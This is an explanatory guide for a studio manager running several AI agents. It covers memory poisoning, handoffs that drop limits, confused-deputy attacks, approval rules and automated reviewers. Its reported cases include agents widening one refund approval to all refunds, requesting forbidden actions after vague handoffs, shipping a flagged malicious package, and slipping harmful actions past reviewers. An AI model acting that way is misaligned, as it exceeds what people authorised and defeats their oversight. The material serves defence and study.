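In tests, the attack succeeded 8.0% of the time. But the guarantee weakens quickly with more poisoned memories. With three among the 20, the same formula gives 68%. Operators can't tell which guarantee applies unless they know how many memories are poisoned.

Ouyang and Hou prove that an "untrusted" label persists through any number of summaries if every link in the chain stays above the threshold. Their proof doesn't cover whether the software will find each link and score it correctly, and MemLineage failed at those steps in their own tests.

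Louck used a computer to check all 3,270 possible states of a small model with three memory slots and at most two sessions. He found none in which an untrusted memory authorised an important action without the required confirmation. He extends the result to larger systems with an argument that is partly machine-checked and partly worked out by hand. The guarantee depends on the software labelling every item's origin correctly, and it does not cover memory shared between agents.

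Jiang and colleagues prove that in PerMIT, the user either typed every value that reaches a sensitive tool or confirmed it for that tool. Software has checked the proof for a single user and interactions of any length. The proof assumes that the system labels sources correctly, doesn't alter stored entries and shows the user exactly what it will use. It also treats anything the user approves as trusted, so if the manager confirms a fraudster's account number, the money can go to the fraudster without violating the theorem. Confirmations aren't limited to one task or date either, so the agent could use the same account number in a later payment without asking again.

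All the proofs about origin labels depend on the initial label being correct, and people can cause a wrong label without noticing. SAFE-Mem gives full authority to what a user writes in the chat, but only descriptive authority to an attached document. If the manager pasted the brochure into her message instead of attaching it, the software would presumably treat the printer's claims as her own.

### What the studio manager can do

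These are research systems, and the manager can't install one in a product that another company hosts. She can ask the vendor whether the product records the source of each memory separately from its text, and whether it checks that record before an agent acts. Whatever the answer, she can reduce how much outside text the agents store and review what they share.

The inbox, recruiting and expenses agents all read text from strangers. They don't need to save summaries of it, because the originals remain in the mailbox, the applicant database and the bookkeeping service. They can save just a reference instead, such as "see the printer's email of 3 March", as with the candidate's pay demand. An agent that follows the reference will see who sent the email and what it said. The email could still mislead that agent, but the agent would not mistake it for the studio's own decision.

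Storing less also reduces exposure. If using references cuts the number of documents stored across the firm from 1,000 a week to 100, the weekly chance of storing at least one hostile document falls from 63% to about 10% at the invented rate. If she keeps the coordinator, it should store no outside text, since the other agents rely on its instructions.

The agents may not follow an instruction to save less, so the manager should regularly check what each one has saved. She can search for words such as "approved", "authorised", "always" and "prefers", which often mark a claim about what the studio has decided. If she can't trace such an entry to something she or a colleague said, she should delete it. She should also check the common workspace and the saved skills, because planted text there can reach every agent too.

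A person should review any other entry before agents can share it. The reviewer needs to see the original document as well as the summary, because the summary may omit the detail that would raise suspicion. PerMIT's confirmation screen shows the exact value, the user's original instruction and the source, and the reviewer can ask for the same three things when an agent proposes an entry.

The reviewer can also use SAFE-Mem's distinction between kinds of claim as a rule. A description from outside can go into shared memory if it includes its source, for example "The printer's brochure lists a five-day turnaround". A preference, rule or permission should come only from someone at the studio who is entitled to set it. The reviewer should write those entries herself, because she could easily miss a claim that came from elsewhere when approving an agent's wording.

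Jiang and colleagues also propose having many users review each entry and making it generally available once enough of them endorse it. In their experiment with communities of 12 to 90 agents, entries needed ten endorsements, and none of the 12 planted ones got them. At a twelve-person studio, collecting ten endorsements would take time from nearly everyone. A single reviewer is more practical, but any mistake that reviewer makes reaches every agent, so payments still need a person's approval as a last check.

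The review will be quick if the shared memory stays small. The manager has already limited it to the time zone, the office address and the closing days. She knows all of these, so she can reject any change an agent proposes based on an outside email.

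## Passing tasks and authority between agents

Even when shared memory is small and well checked, agents still exchange messages outside it. When the coordinator asks the expenses agent to do something, the message can pass on permission to act as well as information, and Grok Bot has no switch to hold the message back. A mistake in the message can lead to a wrong payment the same day.

### What a handoff loses

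An agent that receives a task from another agent also needs to know the task's limits, the reason for it, how sure the sender is, and who authorised it. A request such as "please refund the café" makes sense without any of these, so it doesn't look incomplete when the sender leaves them out.

An agent that receives a task without the reason for it can't tell when the task has stopped making sense, and if the sender leaves out its doubts, the receiver may treat a guess as a fact. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a case of this in which several agents worked in sequence to estimate a probability. The later agents settled on a confident figure without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence.

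Small losses add up over several handoffs. Suppose a limit has a 95% chance of surviving each handoff, an invented figure, and each loss is independent of the others. The chance that it survives four handoffs is

$$0.95^4 \approx 0.81$$

If the task has three such limits, the chance that all three survive is only 54%.

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, studied these losses in 1,296 runs with six model configurations. In one task, an agent had to share a summary outside the company, which required security-review approval that nobody had given. A reviewing agent identified the missing approval. The next step produced a handoff, and another agent chose an action based on it without seeing the full policy. In one example, the handoff still mentioned the approval but called it a formality. The last agent noted that the approval was missing but asked to send the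 summary anyway.

The table shows how often different kinds of handoff weakened the limit, and how often the last agent then asked to do something forbidden.

| What the handoff did with the limit | Limit weakened or lost | Forbidden action |
|---|---|---|
| Passed it on in full | 0% | 0% |
| Cited an earlier, similar case | 38.3% | 24.2% |
| Fitted it into an existing plan | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Repeatedly described the risk as low | 76.4% | 33.3% |
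| Left it for the next agent to settle | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Summarised it several times | 97.2% | 31.9% |

These percentages don't show how often a real product would lose a limit. The tasks were synthetic, and the researchers deliberately set up each kind of handoff and told the last agent not to let a mere caveat stop it. But the comparison with the first row is still informative, because agents that received the limit in full never asked for a forbidden action. Leaving the limit for the next agent to settle did the most harm. That is a concern in Grok Bot, where xAI says Bots in a group chat assign ownership of work among themselves.

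The researchers also repaired 64 handoffs by restoring four details: the instruction to stop, the unmet condition, who could resolve it, and what the agent could do in the meantime. The rate of forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to zero. In a related test, adding only the instruction to stop also reduced the rate to zero, while adding only the unmet condition left it at 73.4%. So "Do not send this until security approves it" is a much better way to pass on a limit than "the approval is missing."

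The sender could avoid these losses by passing on everything it has, but a longer context can cause mistakes of its own. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) models this trade-off. It defines the handoff tax as the cost of starting from a summary instead of the full material, after allowing for the benefit of a shorter context. If context length made no difference, the tax would be

$$h = G_M - G_H$$

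where $G_M$ and $G_H$ are the negative logarithms of the chance of success with the summary and with the full material. If an agent succeeds 90% of the time with the full material and 80% with a summary, the tax is about 0.12. This is a stylised model, so it can't tell an operator how much to include. Limits are usually short, though, and a sender can copy them word for word even when it summarises the rest.

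### The confused deputy

Even a complete message can cause harm if the receiving agent can do things the sender isn't allowed to do. This is the confused deputy problem, in which someone gets a program to use authority that they themselves lack. The name comes from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers.

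Tymshare's customers could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler had permission to write in its own directory so that it could store usage statistics there, but the directory also held the company's billing records. One customer named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system allowed the compiler to overwrite the billing records because it had permission to write in that directory.

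The compiler had authority from both the customer and the company, and no way to indicate which it was using. Hardy's solution was a capability, a single item that identifies a file and grants permission to use it. The customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of typing a filename. A customer who had no capability for the billing file couldn't give one to the compiler.

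An agent can give people information they don't have access to themselves. In an example from *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026), an employee who can't open the personnel database asks an agent for everyone's salary. The agent can open the database, so it answers.

Suppose the design firm used a product that kept each agent's logins separate but let the agents message one another. The inbox agent couldn't open the bookkeeping service, but it could ask the expenses agent to prepare a refund there. Separate logins don't limit what one agent can persuade another to do.

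*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes how an attacker could exploit a handoff between agents. A user asks a coordinating agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. A message from the attacker requests a payment, and the coordinating agent passes the request to a finance agent without mentioning that its own task was only to read. The payment service can confirm the finance agent's login, but it can't detect that the user never asked for a payment.

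The expenses agent can't refuse every request from agents with less access, because the coordinator has no accounts and its whole job is to make such requests. The expenses agent needs to check whose permission the coordinator is passing on and what that permission covers.

### How one refund became all refunds

Suppose the manager has kept all four agents. A client, Alder Café, paid twice for the same proof. The firm's owner emails the manager to approve a $200 refund, and the manager forwards the email to the coordinator. The coordinator messages the expenses agent: "Refunds are approved. Please go ahead."

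Three other clients have asked for refunds of 350, 900 and 1,400 dollars, and the owner hasn't decided on any of them. The expenses agent prepares all four refunds, totaling 2,850 dollars, and marks each one as approved. The manager still has to make the payments herself, but when she sees the word "approved" she may assume that the owner has since agreed to the other three.

No outsider misled anyone, and the expenses agent did what the message asked. The permission widened because the coordinator left out the client, the amount and the owner's name. It could have sent this record instead:

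| Field | What the coordinator's message said | What the record should say |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Refunds | Prepare one refund to Alder Café for the proof it paid for twice |
| Limit | Nothing | 200 dollars in total, once. Do not prepare any other refund; ask the owner if another seems due |
| Authoriser | Nothing | The firm's owner |
| Expiry | Nothing | When the manager makes the payment, or at 17:00 on Friday 11 December if that is sooner |
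| Source | Nothing | The owner's email to the manager, 9 December, 10:14 |

The limit includes an instruction to stop, which mattered most in the repair tests by Sun and colleagues. The expiry date keeps the expenses agent from reusing the approval in January. The source lets the manager check the record against the owner's words. She should do this because the coordinator could fill in all five fields and still get them wrong.

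*DelegateGuard* (2026) proposes a general rule that would have prevented the mistake. Its software turns the user's authorisation into a grant that covers the purpose, the data, the permitted operations, where the results may go, and how far agents may pass the task on. Each handoff can narrow the grant but never widen it. If $A_i$ is the set of actions allowed after handoff $i$, the rule is

$$A_{i+1} \subseteq A_i$$

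An agent could narrow the "refunds" permission to a single 200-dollar refund to Alder Café, because "refunds" covers that payment. The coordinator instead took permission for that one payment and widened it to "refunds".

The rule isn't enough for money, because two agents can follow it and still overspend. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) points out that agents can each hold the same narrow permission when only one should use it. If the coordinator sends the 200-dollar record to the expenses agent and also tells the inbox agent to offer the café a credit, the café could receive 400 dollars. Someone has to record in one place how much of the limit remains. At the design firm, that place can be the café's account in the bookkeeping service. Only the expenses agent should act on the record, and it should first check the account for an earlier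 refund or credit.

### What studies of failed teams found

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, examined 1,642 recorded runs from seven frameworks for building agent teams, mostly on coding, mathematics and general assistant tasks. Six experts studied about 150 runs and listed 14 kinds of failure. Three annotators refined the definitions until they agreed closely (Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement). A language model then labelled the full set, with a kappa of 0.77 against the human labels.

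The researchers attributed 44% of the failures to system design, 32% to misalignment between agents, and 24% to poor checking of the result. These percentages add up to 100, so they appear to be shares of the failures found, not of the runs. The most common single failure was repeating steps (15.7%).

Agents seem to lose information in handoffs comparatively rarely. They withheld important information in 0.85% of failures and ignored another agent's input in 1.9%. However, coding and mathematics tasks probably involve few permissions that could be lost. If one agent failed to pass on a limit and another then broke it, the annotators might also have counted that as disobeying the task's requirements, which made up 11.8% of failures.

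It is harder to tell whether a better model would have prevented these failures. To investigate, Cemri and colleagues changed the team's design but kept the same model, GPT-4o, so any improvement came from the design. In ChatDev, a framework whose agents play the staff of a software company, clearer roles raised the success rate by 9.4%, and an added check against the overall goal raised it by 15.6%.

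But the categories don't cleanly separate coordination problems from model problems. In another framework, GPT-4o had 39% fewer "system design" failures than Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the same design. The 32% for misalignment between agents also includes cases where an agent's actions didn't match its own reasoning (13.2%), which could happen to an agent working alone. Without them, the share falls to about 19%. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites a study that attributes roughly one in three failures to miscoordination. It lists the same kinds of failure, so this is probably the same result rather than independent confirmation.

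Sun and colleagues isolated the handoff more effectively by confirming that the reviewing agent had identified the limit before they varied the handoff. A failure to notice the limit therefore couldn't explain the losses. The last agent's response still depended on its model and instructions.

The teams in the 2025 study failed on 41% to 86.7% of tasks, but they used models that are now old. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) covers more than 2,500 runs with newer models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6. In each of its 488 scenarios, every agent had private files and worked for a different person or organisation. Software tagged events in the records, and the researchers checked the important tags against logs of the agents' actions.

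They identified 20 kinds of failure, including several that would matter in the refund case. Agents dropped or broadened limits such as price ceilings, acted on lapsed approvals, and left records that nobody could trace back to the original permission. In one run, a coordinator obtained a legal decision allowing a discount only if price protection lasted at most 12 months and the renewal cap was 7%. It never passed the decision to the agent responsible for the customer's record, so the final record lacked those terms. In another scenario, a security agent flagged a malicious software package to be blocked, but the release agent shipped it.

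The researchers found no case of an agent checking another agent's factual claim against the source. At the design firm, the expenses agent would probably accept the coordinator's word about the refunds too. The study doesn't estimate how often the failures occur, because the researchers usually tested each model only with the software built for it and couldn't separate the model's effects from the software's. It shows that newer models still make these mistakes, but not whether they make fewer.

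*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) examined 3,211 failed runs and concluded that teams' failure to repair, check and agree on their work was a larger problem than isolated first mistakes. In 78.6% of the runs, agents failed both to recover from an error and to reach consensus. Because the analysis covers only failed runs, it can't show how often successful teams made the same mistakes and corrected them.

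Bad handoffs are also difficult to find afterwards. *BRIDGE* (2026) looks for limits that an agent dropped, sent to the wrong agent, or received and ignored. In a test on 562 runs, its automated diagnosis scored 69.8% on F1, a measure that penalises both missed problems and false alarms. An operator using such a tool would still miss some bad handoffs or investigate some that were fine.

### Free conversation or a fixed form

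Agents can hand over work in ordinary messages or by filling in a form that software checks. Messages need no preparation and let an agent ask questions or mention something that a form wouldn't have a field for. xAI chose messages for Grok Bot, so a vague one may go unnoticed unless the manager reads the Bots' chats.

In a structured handoff, the sender must supply information in a fixed format. *Maat* (2026) proposes software that checks whether the required fields are present, whether names and other details stay consistent across handoffs, and whether each agent keeps to its role. Such software would reject the message "Refunds are approved" because it doesn't include an amount or authoriser.

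Sun and colleagues provide some evidence for this approach. When agents summarised a limit several times but kept the fixed fields, the handoff weakened the limit in 27.8% of runs and no forbidden action followed. Without the fixed fields, the handoff weakened the limit in 97.2% of runs, and forbidden actions followed in 31.9%. Shekkizhar and colleagues found that agents verified one another's claims only when the procedure forced them to.

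Someone has to choose the form's fields and keep them up to date, and an agent may fail a task because it can't produce the right format. *MASLab* (2025) reports an extreme case in which format errors caused more than half of one system's incorrect results on two of three benchmarks. The system used a small model, Qwen-2.5-14B, and current models probably do much better. A harder problem is that software can check that the authoriser field contains "the owner", but this doesn't show whether the owner approved anything.

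At the design firm, the Bots can use ordinary messages to discuss available interview times or ask about a receipt. A task that spends money, contacts a client or changes an official record should come with the five fields. The manager can save this format as a skill for all her Bots, but a skill is still an instruction that they may not follow, so the payment needs its own check.

The team needs both the record and the check. When Sun and colleagues told the last agent to check for authorisation, forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to 1.6%, even though the handoffs were as faulty as before. But another agent that reads the same faulty handoff without such an instruction may still act on it. If the manager catches the three extra refunds, she should also correct the coordinator's message and delete any memory entry based on it.

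### What agent-to-agent protocols carry

The design firm's agents all run in one product. Agents from different companies need a common message format, and the main one is Agent2Agent (A2A). Google launched it in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation, and the first stable version followed in March 2026, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* distinguishes A2A, which connects agents to each other, from MCP, which connects an agent to tools and data.

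A2A lets an agent publish a card that describes what it can do. The publisher can sign the card, so other agents can confirm which web domain it came from. But *A2ABreak* (2026) points out that A2A has no way to verify the skills the publisher claims on the card.

An A2A agent can also pause a task and ask for authorisation. If another agent gave it the task, that agent can pause too and pass the request back, and so on until it reaches a person. However, AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) explains that A2A leaves the scope, duration and withdrawal of the person's permission to whoever builds the agents or issues their credentials. The current draft also warns agents not to assume that a credential obtained for one step covers later messages in the same task.

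Comparing A2A with the refund record shows the gaps:

| Field in the refund record | What A2A provides |
|---|---|
| Task | A task number and free text, but no standard field that names the operation |
| Limit | No standard meaning |
| Authoriser | No standard way to identify the person or organisation that started the chain |
| Expiry | No standard rule for how long an approval lasts |
| Source | No standard record of who passed the task to whom |

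Developers can add these fields through extensions, but both sides have to support the same extension. AGNTCY gives an example of a suitable permission, which lists the approving person, the chain of agents, the task, the allowed action and an expiry time. AGNTCY promotes its own identity service, which doesn't yet issue such permissions. Until permissions like this are common, an operator can put the check where the agent calls a tool. An MCP request includes the tool's name, so software can block a "create refund" call even if the message between the agents was vague.

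Adding fields doesn't by itself stop an agent from widening them. *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems* (2026) tested a chain of A2A agents, including a case where the scope widened along the way and nothing in the workflow forced it to narrow. The agents proved their authorisation with a code made from a shared secret key. Any agent with the key can make a valid code, so the code doesn't prove who gave the original permission.

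*AIP* (2026) proposes permissions that an agent can narrow before passing them on, with a record of where they came from. Ordinary signed tokens are less convenient because an agent has to obtain a new token to narrow its permissions. AIP can also include a spending limit, but the limit only caps each permission. Other software has to track the running total, so the agents could still pay the café twice.

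A client's agent might tell the firm's inbox agent that the owner has approved a 900-dollar refund. A signed card can show which company published the client's agent, but not whether the owner approved the refund. The inbox agent should treat the message as a refund request, and the manager should look for the approval in the owner's email.

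## Choosing which actions need a person's approval

The manager can look up the owner's email to settle one disputed refund, but she can't investigate everything her agents do. She needs approval rules, which are settings that determine which actions an agent may take alone, which need a person's consent and which are barred. An agent can do serious harm before anyone looks if the rules are too loose, but if they are too strict, she will get so many requests that she stops reading them and approves harmful ones.

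### Sorting actions by what a mistake would do

An agent can act alone if a mistake would be easy to undo, would affect no one outside the firm and would cost little. Any other action should need a person's approval. Emailing a client, for example, costs nothing but should need approval because no one can take the email back once the client has read it.

A bar makes sense where one careless approval could do severe damage and a person can easily do the job instead.

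| Action | Reversible? | Who is affected | Cost of a mistake | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search or label mail; draft a reply | Yes | The firm | A few minutes | Act alone |
| Enter a bill or prepare a payment for the manager to check | Yes | The firm | A few minutes, if she checks it | Act alone |
| Email a client or an applicant | No | Someone outside | A leak or a lost client | Ask first |
| Move an interview | Partly | The applicant | A missed interview | Ask first |
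| Delete mail or records | Sometimes | The firm and its clients | Lost work or evidence | Ask first |
| Reject an applicant | Rarely | The applicant | An unfair decision | Barred |
| Pay, or change a supplier's bank details | Rarely | The firm and the supplier | Thousands of dollars | Barred |
| Change passwords, permissions or connected apps | Yes, if someone notices | Everyone at the firm | Access to every account | Barred |

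The rules should also limit how many items an agent can change at once without a person's approval. Mislabeling one email causes no trouble, but mislabeling 5,000 could leave the mailbox unusable for days. The manager could require approval for any change to more than 20 items at once.

### What the vendors ask about by default

| Product | Runs without asking | Needs consent | Barred |
|---|---|---|---|
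| OpenAI's dots | Reading and note-taking in unassigned research; other actions that the rules allow | Whatever the built-in rules or the user's own rules specify | In unassigned research: sending messages, changing content through plugins, controlling a browser or computer |
| Claude Duet | Actions that pass an automated check | Sending, paying, signing and deleting | Trading securities, moving money between bank accounts, using someone else's account |
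| Grok Bot | Most actions | Whatever the automated reviewer flags or the user's rules cover | Nothing that the user can set |

Dots start with built-in rules for when to act and when to ask, and users can add their own, according to Engadget's *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents*. In OpenAI's example, a dot noticed that a tester had forgotten to bill a publication for an article, prepared the invoice, and sent it after the tester approved. This is a good pattern for office work because the agent does the tedious part and the person sees the finished document before it goes out.

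Dots also look for useful information when nobody has given them a task. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking* reports that the user's rules can't override the limits on this research. But the dot can save private notes, so unassigned research could lead to memory poisoning. At launch, users couldn't view or edit individual memories. They could only reset the dot, which also deleted its conversations and scheduled tasks.

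Claude Duet, Anthropic's personal agent, shows the user the proposed action, its destination and its content before asking for consent. Help Net Security's *Anthropic details what stops Claude Duet from going rogue* (2026) reports that payments and new accounts need consent every time. The same rules apply to routines that run in the background.

Reports differ on which messages Duet needs approval to send. Business Today reports that it requires approval before sending messages, while Help Net Security refers to "potentially sensitive" ones. A buyer can find out by asking Duet to send a harmless message to another of her own addresses.

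The strictest part of Duet's design is its list of actions it won't take even with the user's consent. The list protects a user who approves requests without reading them, or whom a fraudster has talked into approving one. She has to move money between her own accounts herself, which seems a minor inconvenience. The list doesn't prevent all losses, though, because Duet can still buy from a dishonest seller if she approves the purchase.

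Grok Bot leaves more to a model's judgment. Its Auto Review, which is on by default, has a separate model check each action before it runs. The user gets an approval card only when that model flags the action for approval or one of her own rules requires it. xAI's approvals page, in a version dated 23 November 2026, recommends explicit limits on sending, publishing, purchases, deletion, permission changes and the acceptance of legal terms, but the operator has to set them. If the manager connects the client mailbox and writes no rule, she can't be sure in advance which emails will need her approval.

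Her rules can allow an action automatically or make the Bot ask first, but she can't write one that bars an action. If she presses "Deny" on a card, the Bot won't try that action again until she sends another message. She therefore has to enforce the last three rows of her table by giving the agents limited user accounts and not giving them access to the card account. By contrast, users of Anthropic's Claude apps can set each action to "always allow", "needs approval" or "block", according to Anthropic's *trustworthy agents*.

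### How much one person can review

Suppose the manager keeps all four agents and each takes 60 actions a day. If she has to approve every action and spends 20 seconds on each, the work takes

$$4 \times 60 \times 20\text{ seconds} = 4{,}800\text{ seconds} = 80\text{ minutes}$$

Twenty seconds is enough to read a recipient's name but probably not to open an invoice. At a minute each, the 240 requests would take four hours. If only 24 are consequential and she reviews only those, she can finish in 24 minutes.

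The interruptions matter as well as the total number of requests. Over an eight-hour day, 240 requests average one every two minutes, and 24 average one every 20 minutes. She would do better to review them in two sittings, but Grok Bot makes that awkward because an approval card from a routine or other background work expires after 30 minutes, and the Bot then doesn't take the action. An earlier version of xAI's page put the limit at about 10 minutes.

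She can avoid the time limit by having the agents leave finished drafts and prepared payments in the mailbox and the bookkeeping service, where they don't expire. At eleven and four she opens each list, sends the drafts that are right and makes the payments that are correct. Similar items appear side by side, so a duplicate refund is easier to spot than on two cards an hour apart.

### How people approve repeated requests

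Anthropic calls the loss of attention under repeated requests "approval fatigue". Its *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approved 93% of permission requests. In August, the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* put the share at 97%.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading, because most requests may deserve approval. To learn whether people would notice a bad request, a researcher has to show them one.

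Anthropic reported such a test with 1,053 paid testers. According to the software developer Simon Willison, the company running the test replaced one permission request partway through each coding session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. Anthropic's automated reviewer would have blocked 89% of these commands. Testers caught fewer of them in longer sessions, which is consistent with fatigue.

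The percentage may differ at the design firm. Anthropic published the study to support a change to its own product, and the testers may have had little to lose if a command went wrong. A manager who has to answer to the client for mistakes would probably read more carefully. Still, the testers missed a command that was meant to look dangerous, and a wrong figure in an ordinary invoice is harder to spot.

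Evidence from real use also supports this. In flagged Claude Code sessions, manual approval was more than twice as likely as automated review to let through harmful actions that the user hadn't requested, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic to put AI in charge of reviewing Claude Code actions* (2026). This evidence is weaker than the experiment, because people who approve actions manually may do different work from those who use automated review.

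People also weaken the approval rules to stop the requests. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes OpenAI employees doing this with Codex, the company's coding agent. A sizable minority had allowed every command beginning with "python", even though such commands can start almost any program. One settings file permanently allowed a command that launches another agent with its protections off. If staff at an AI company do this, a busy studio manager might too.

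In Grok Bot, the "Always allow" button on a card approves the action and saves a rule for similar ones, which makes it easy to create a permanent rule while approving a single action. Users can press a version of the button even on an expired card. They should use "Allow once" and write their permanent rules separately, when they aren't trying to send an email.

### What automated reviewers add

An automated reviewer is a second model that judges an action before the agent takes it. It can check every action without tiring, and because reviewing is its only job, it has less incentive to get the task finished.

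In Claude Code, the reviewer is a classifier called auto mode. Claude Code shows it the conversation but withholds what the agent's tools return, so that text on a hostile web page can't reach it directly, according to The Decoder's *Claude Code's new Auto Mode tries to balance safety and speed*. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval if the agent can't make progress. Duet uses the same classifier for actions that don't need the user's consent, according to The Indian Express.

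OpenAI's version, Auto-review, checks only actions outside a sandbox, a restricted area in which Codex can work freely. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions, 720 of them outside the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 and refused seven. In four of the seven, the agent found a safer way, so a person had to deal with three requests instead of 720.

How many bad actions these reviewers miss depends on the test. The company Backslash Security cites Anthropic's first published results, which came from Anthropic's own evaluation. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, later tested them with simulated cyberattacks. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that researchers from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and ETH Zurich used 128 deliberately ambiguous requests.

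| Reviewer | Test | Bad actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Actions that went beyond the user's request | 17% |
| Claude Code | Dangerous commands from the study of paid testers | 11% (people missed 86.4%) |
| Claude Code | Apollo's simulated attacks | 12%, then 7% after improvements |
| Claude Code | Ambiguous requests | 81% |
| Codex | Invented cases of going beyond the request | 9.7% |
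| Codex | Invented prompt injections aimed at running code or stealing data | 0.7% |

The 81% comes from the hardest conditions. The requests covered jobs such as restarting services and clearing out old files, and varied in how precisely they specified the task and in how much could go wrong. Some risky changes never reached the classifier, because Claude Code lets an agent edit files in the project folder without review. The test also used a model from early 2026, and another Claude model labelled the actions, with some human checks. But office requests are often vague too. "Clear out the old applicants" leaves unclear which applicants are meant and whether to archive or delete them, so a reviewer that judges actions against the user's request has little information to judge by.

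The Codex reviewer also did worse on a broader prompt injection test that included destructive deletions and data tampering. It missed 9.8% of cases, though OpenAI's researchers considered many of those too minor to block.

An independent evaluation by Trajectory Labs found that none of 720 prompt injection attacks succeeded against Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex's Auto-review. These figures measure the model and the reviewer together, so they don't show how much the reviewer contributed. They also don't cover the safeguards in the vendors' browser extensions.

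False alarms seem to cause little disruption. In Anthropic's March evaluation, the classifier blocked 0.4% of legitimate actions, which would be about one a day at the design firm. All these tests used coding tasks, though, and an email that quotes one client's budget to another looks much like any other email. xAI doesn't state on its approvals and security pages how often Grok Bot's Auto Review makes mistakes.

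An automated reviewer helps less if it only passes the decision to a person. Suppose it flags 89% of dangerous actions, and the person then refuses 13.6% of those it flags. Together they stop

$$0.89 \times 0.136 \approx 12\%$$

This is slightly worse than the testers managed alone. The estimate is probably too pessimistic, since people may read cards more carefully when they see fewer of them, and some of Grok Bot's cards carry a warning such as "This can't be undone". But it is still a reason for the manager to keep the number of cards low and bar the worst actions. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-risk changes themselves.

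### What a single request doesn't show

People and automated reviewers usually judge one proposed action at a time, but actions that are acceptable separately can cause harm together. Suppose the inbox agent saves a list of client contacts to the shared workspace as "contacts.csv" to help it sort mail. Saving a file is routine, so nobody has to approve it. The next day, the recruiting agent asks to email "contacts.csv" to an outside recruiter helping to fill a vacancy. The recipient and filename both look right for a recruiting task. If the manager approves without opening the file, the firm's client list goes to someone who may also work for its competitors.

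The same could happen with the café's refund and credit, since each would look right to someone who saw only that request.

Approval cards also leave out background. A Grok Bot card shows the proposed operation and its inputs, so the manager might see a $350 refund marked "approved" without learning that "approved" came from the coordinator's shortened message. xAI's sample instruction tells the Bot to show the current value, the proposed value and the expected impact before it asks for approval. She should add the source to that list, as in the refund record, and open the original if money or a client's private information is involved, because a misled agent will write a misleading explanation.

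Some actions never trigger a request for approval. Auto Review covers commands, connected apps, computer use, changes to routines and some kinds of delegation, but xAI says it doesn't cover memory writes or most changes to settings. An agent could therefore save "The owner has approved all refunds" to its memory without anyone's approval.

OpenAI's researchers acknowledge a similar gap in Codex. Auto-review checks an action only when the agent asks to leave the sandbox, so an agent hiding its aim could make a harmless-looking request or do the damage inside the sandbox. They also found cases where testers misled the reviewer into approving commands.

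The manager can reduce the problem by approving a whole job just before something leaves the firm. She gets one finished email with its attachment open beside it, instead of separate approval cards for finding the file, attaching it and writing the message. For payments, she compares Friday's full list with the invoices.

### When to relax a rule

After a few weeks of approving good emails, the manager will want to let the inbox agent send some of them alone. She can work out how much her record supports that. If an agent makes errors at a rate $p$ and each email is independent, the chance that $n$ emails contain no error is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that would still give a clean record at least 5% of the time is the 95% upper bound:

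$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

After 300 emails with no error, the bound is about 1%. If the agent sends 200 emails a week, it could still be sending up to two bad ones a week on average. A single error among the 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6%, or three a week. To lower the bound to one bad email a month, she would have to review about 2,600 emails without finding an error, which would take thirteen weeks.

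Two bad emails a week may be tolerable if the mistake is a wrong meeting time, but not if it is sending one client's designs to another.

The calculation assumes that she would have noticed every error. If she would have noticed only half, the bound doubles to 2%. If she would have noticed only 13.6%, the share of dangerous commands that the testers noticed, the bound rises to about 7%, or 15 bad emails a week. She can estimate her own rate by having a colleague slip ten drafts with a wrong price or date into the list over a month. The colleague would stop any that she approves before they are sent.

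The bound also applies only to the kinds of email she reviewed. If 280 of the 300 emails confirmed appointments and 20 answered questions about prices, the bound is still about 1% for appointments but 14% for prices. If the agent handled no complaints or contracts during that time, her record gives no bound for those.

For the same reason, the 300 good emails in her sample are no evidence about attacks if none of the messages the agent answered contained a planted instruction. Attackers also choose their messages deliberately, so someone who learns that the agent now sends appointment emails without approval can write a message to exploit that.

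An agent's record is also weaker evidence after a change of model. According to xAI, Cursor chooses the models behind Grok Bot and may change them, so an agent may be running on a different model next month from the one it used to build its record. Cursor's usage analytics show which model handled each request, and the manager should start a new count when the model changes.

Her record supports a narrow exception, such as confirming a meeting time with a client who is already in the booking calendar. In Grok Bot, an "Ask first" rule takes precedence over an "Allow automatically" rule when both match. If an "Ask first" rule covers all external email, a new "Allow automatically" rule for confirmations will have no effect unless she also excludes them from the first rule.

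She should then read 20 of the confirmations each week after the agent has sent them. If the error rate rose to 5%, she would have a 64% chance of seeing at least one bad email in the first week and an 87% chance within two weeks. If she finds one, she should restore the old rule until she knows the cause.

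## Recording, stopping and undoing what the agents did

To find out why an agent sent a bad email, the studio manager needs a record made at the time. The agent can't supply one, because it keeps only its saved notes from a finished task, and those notes may have caused the mistake. If the mistake has spread, she also has to stop the agents before they copy it further, then correct it in accounts that the agent product doesn't control.

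### How one account number reached six places

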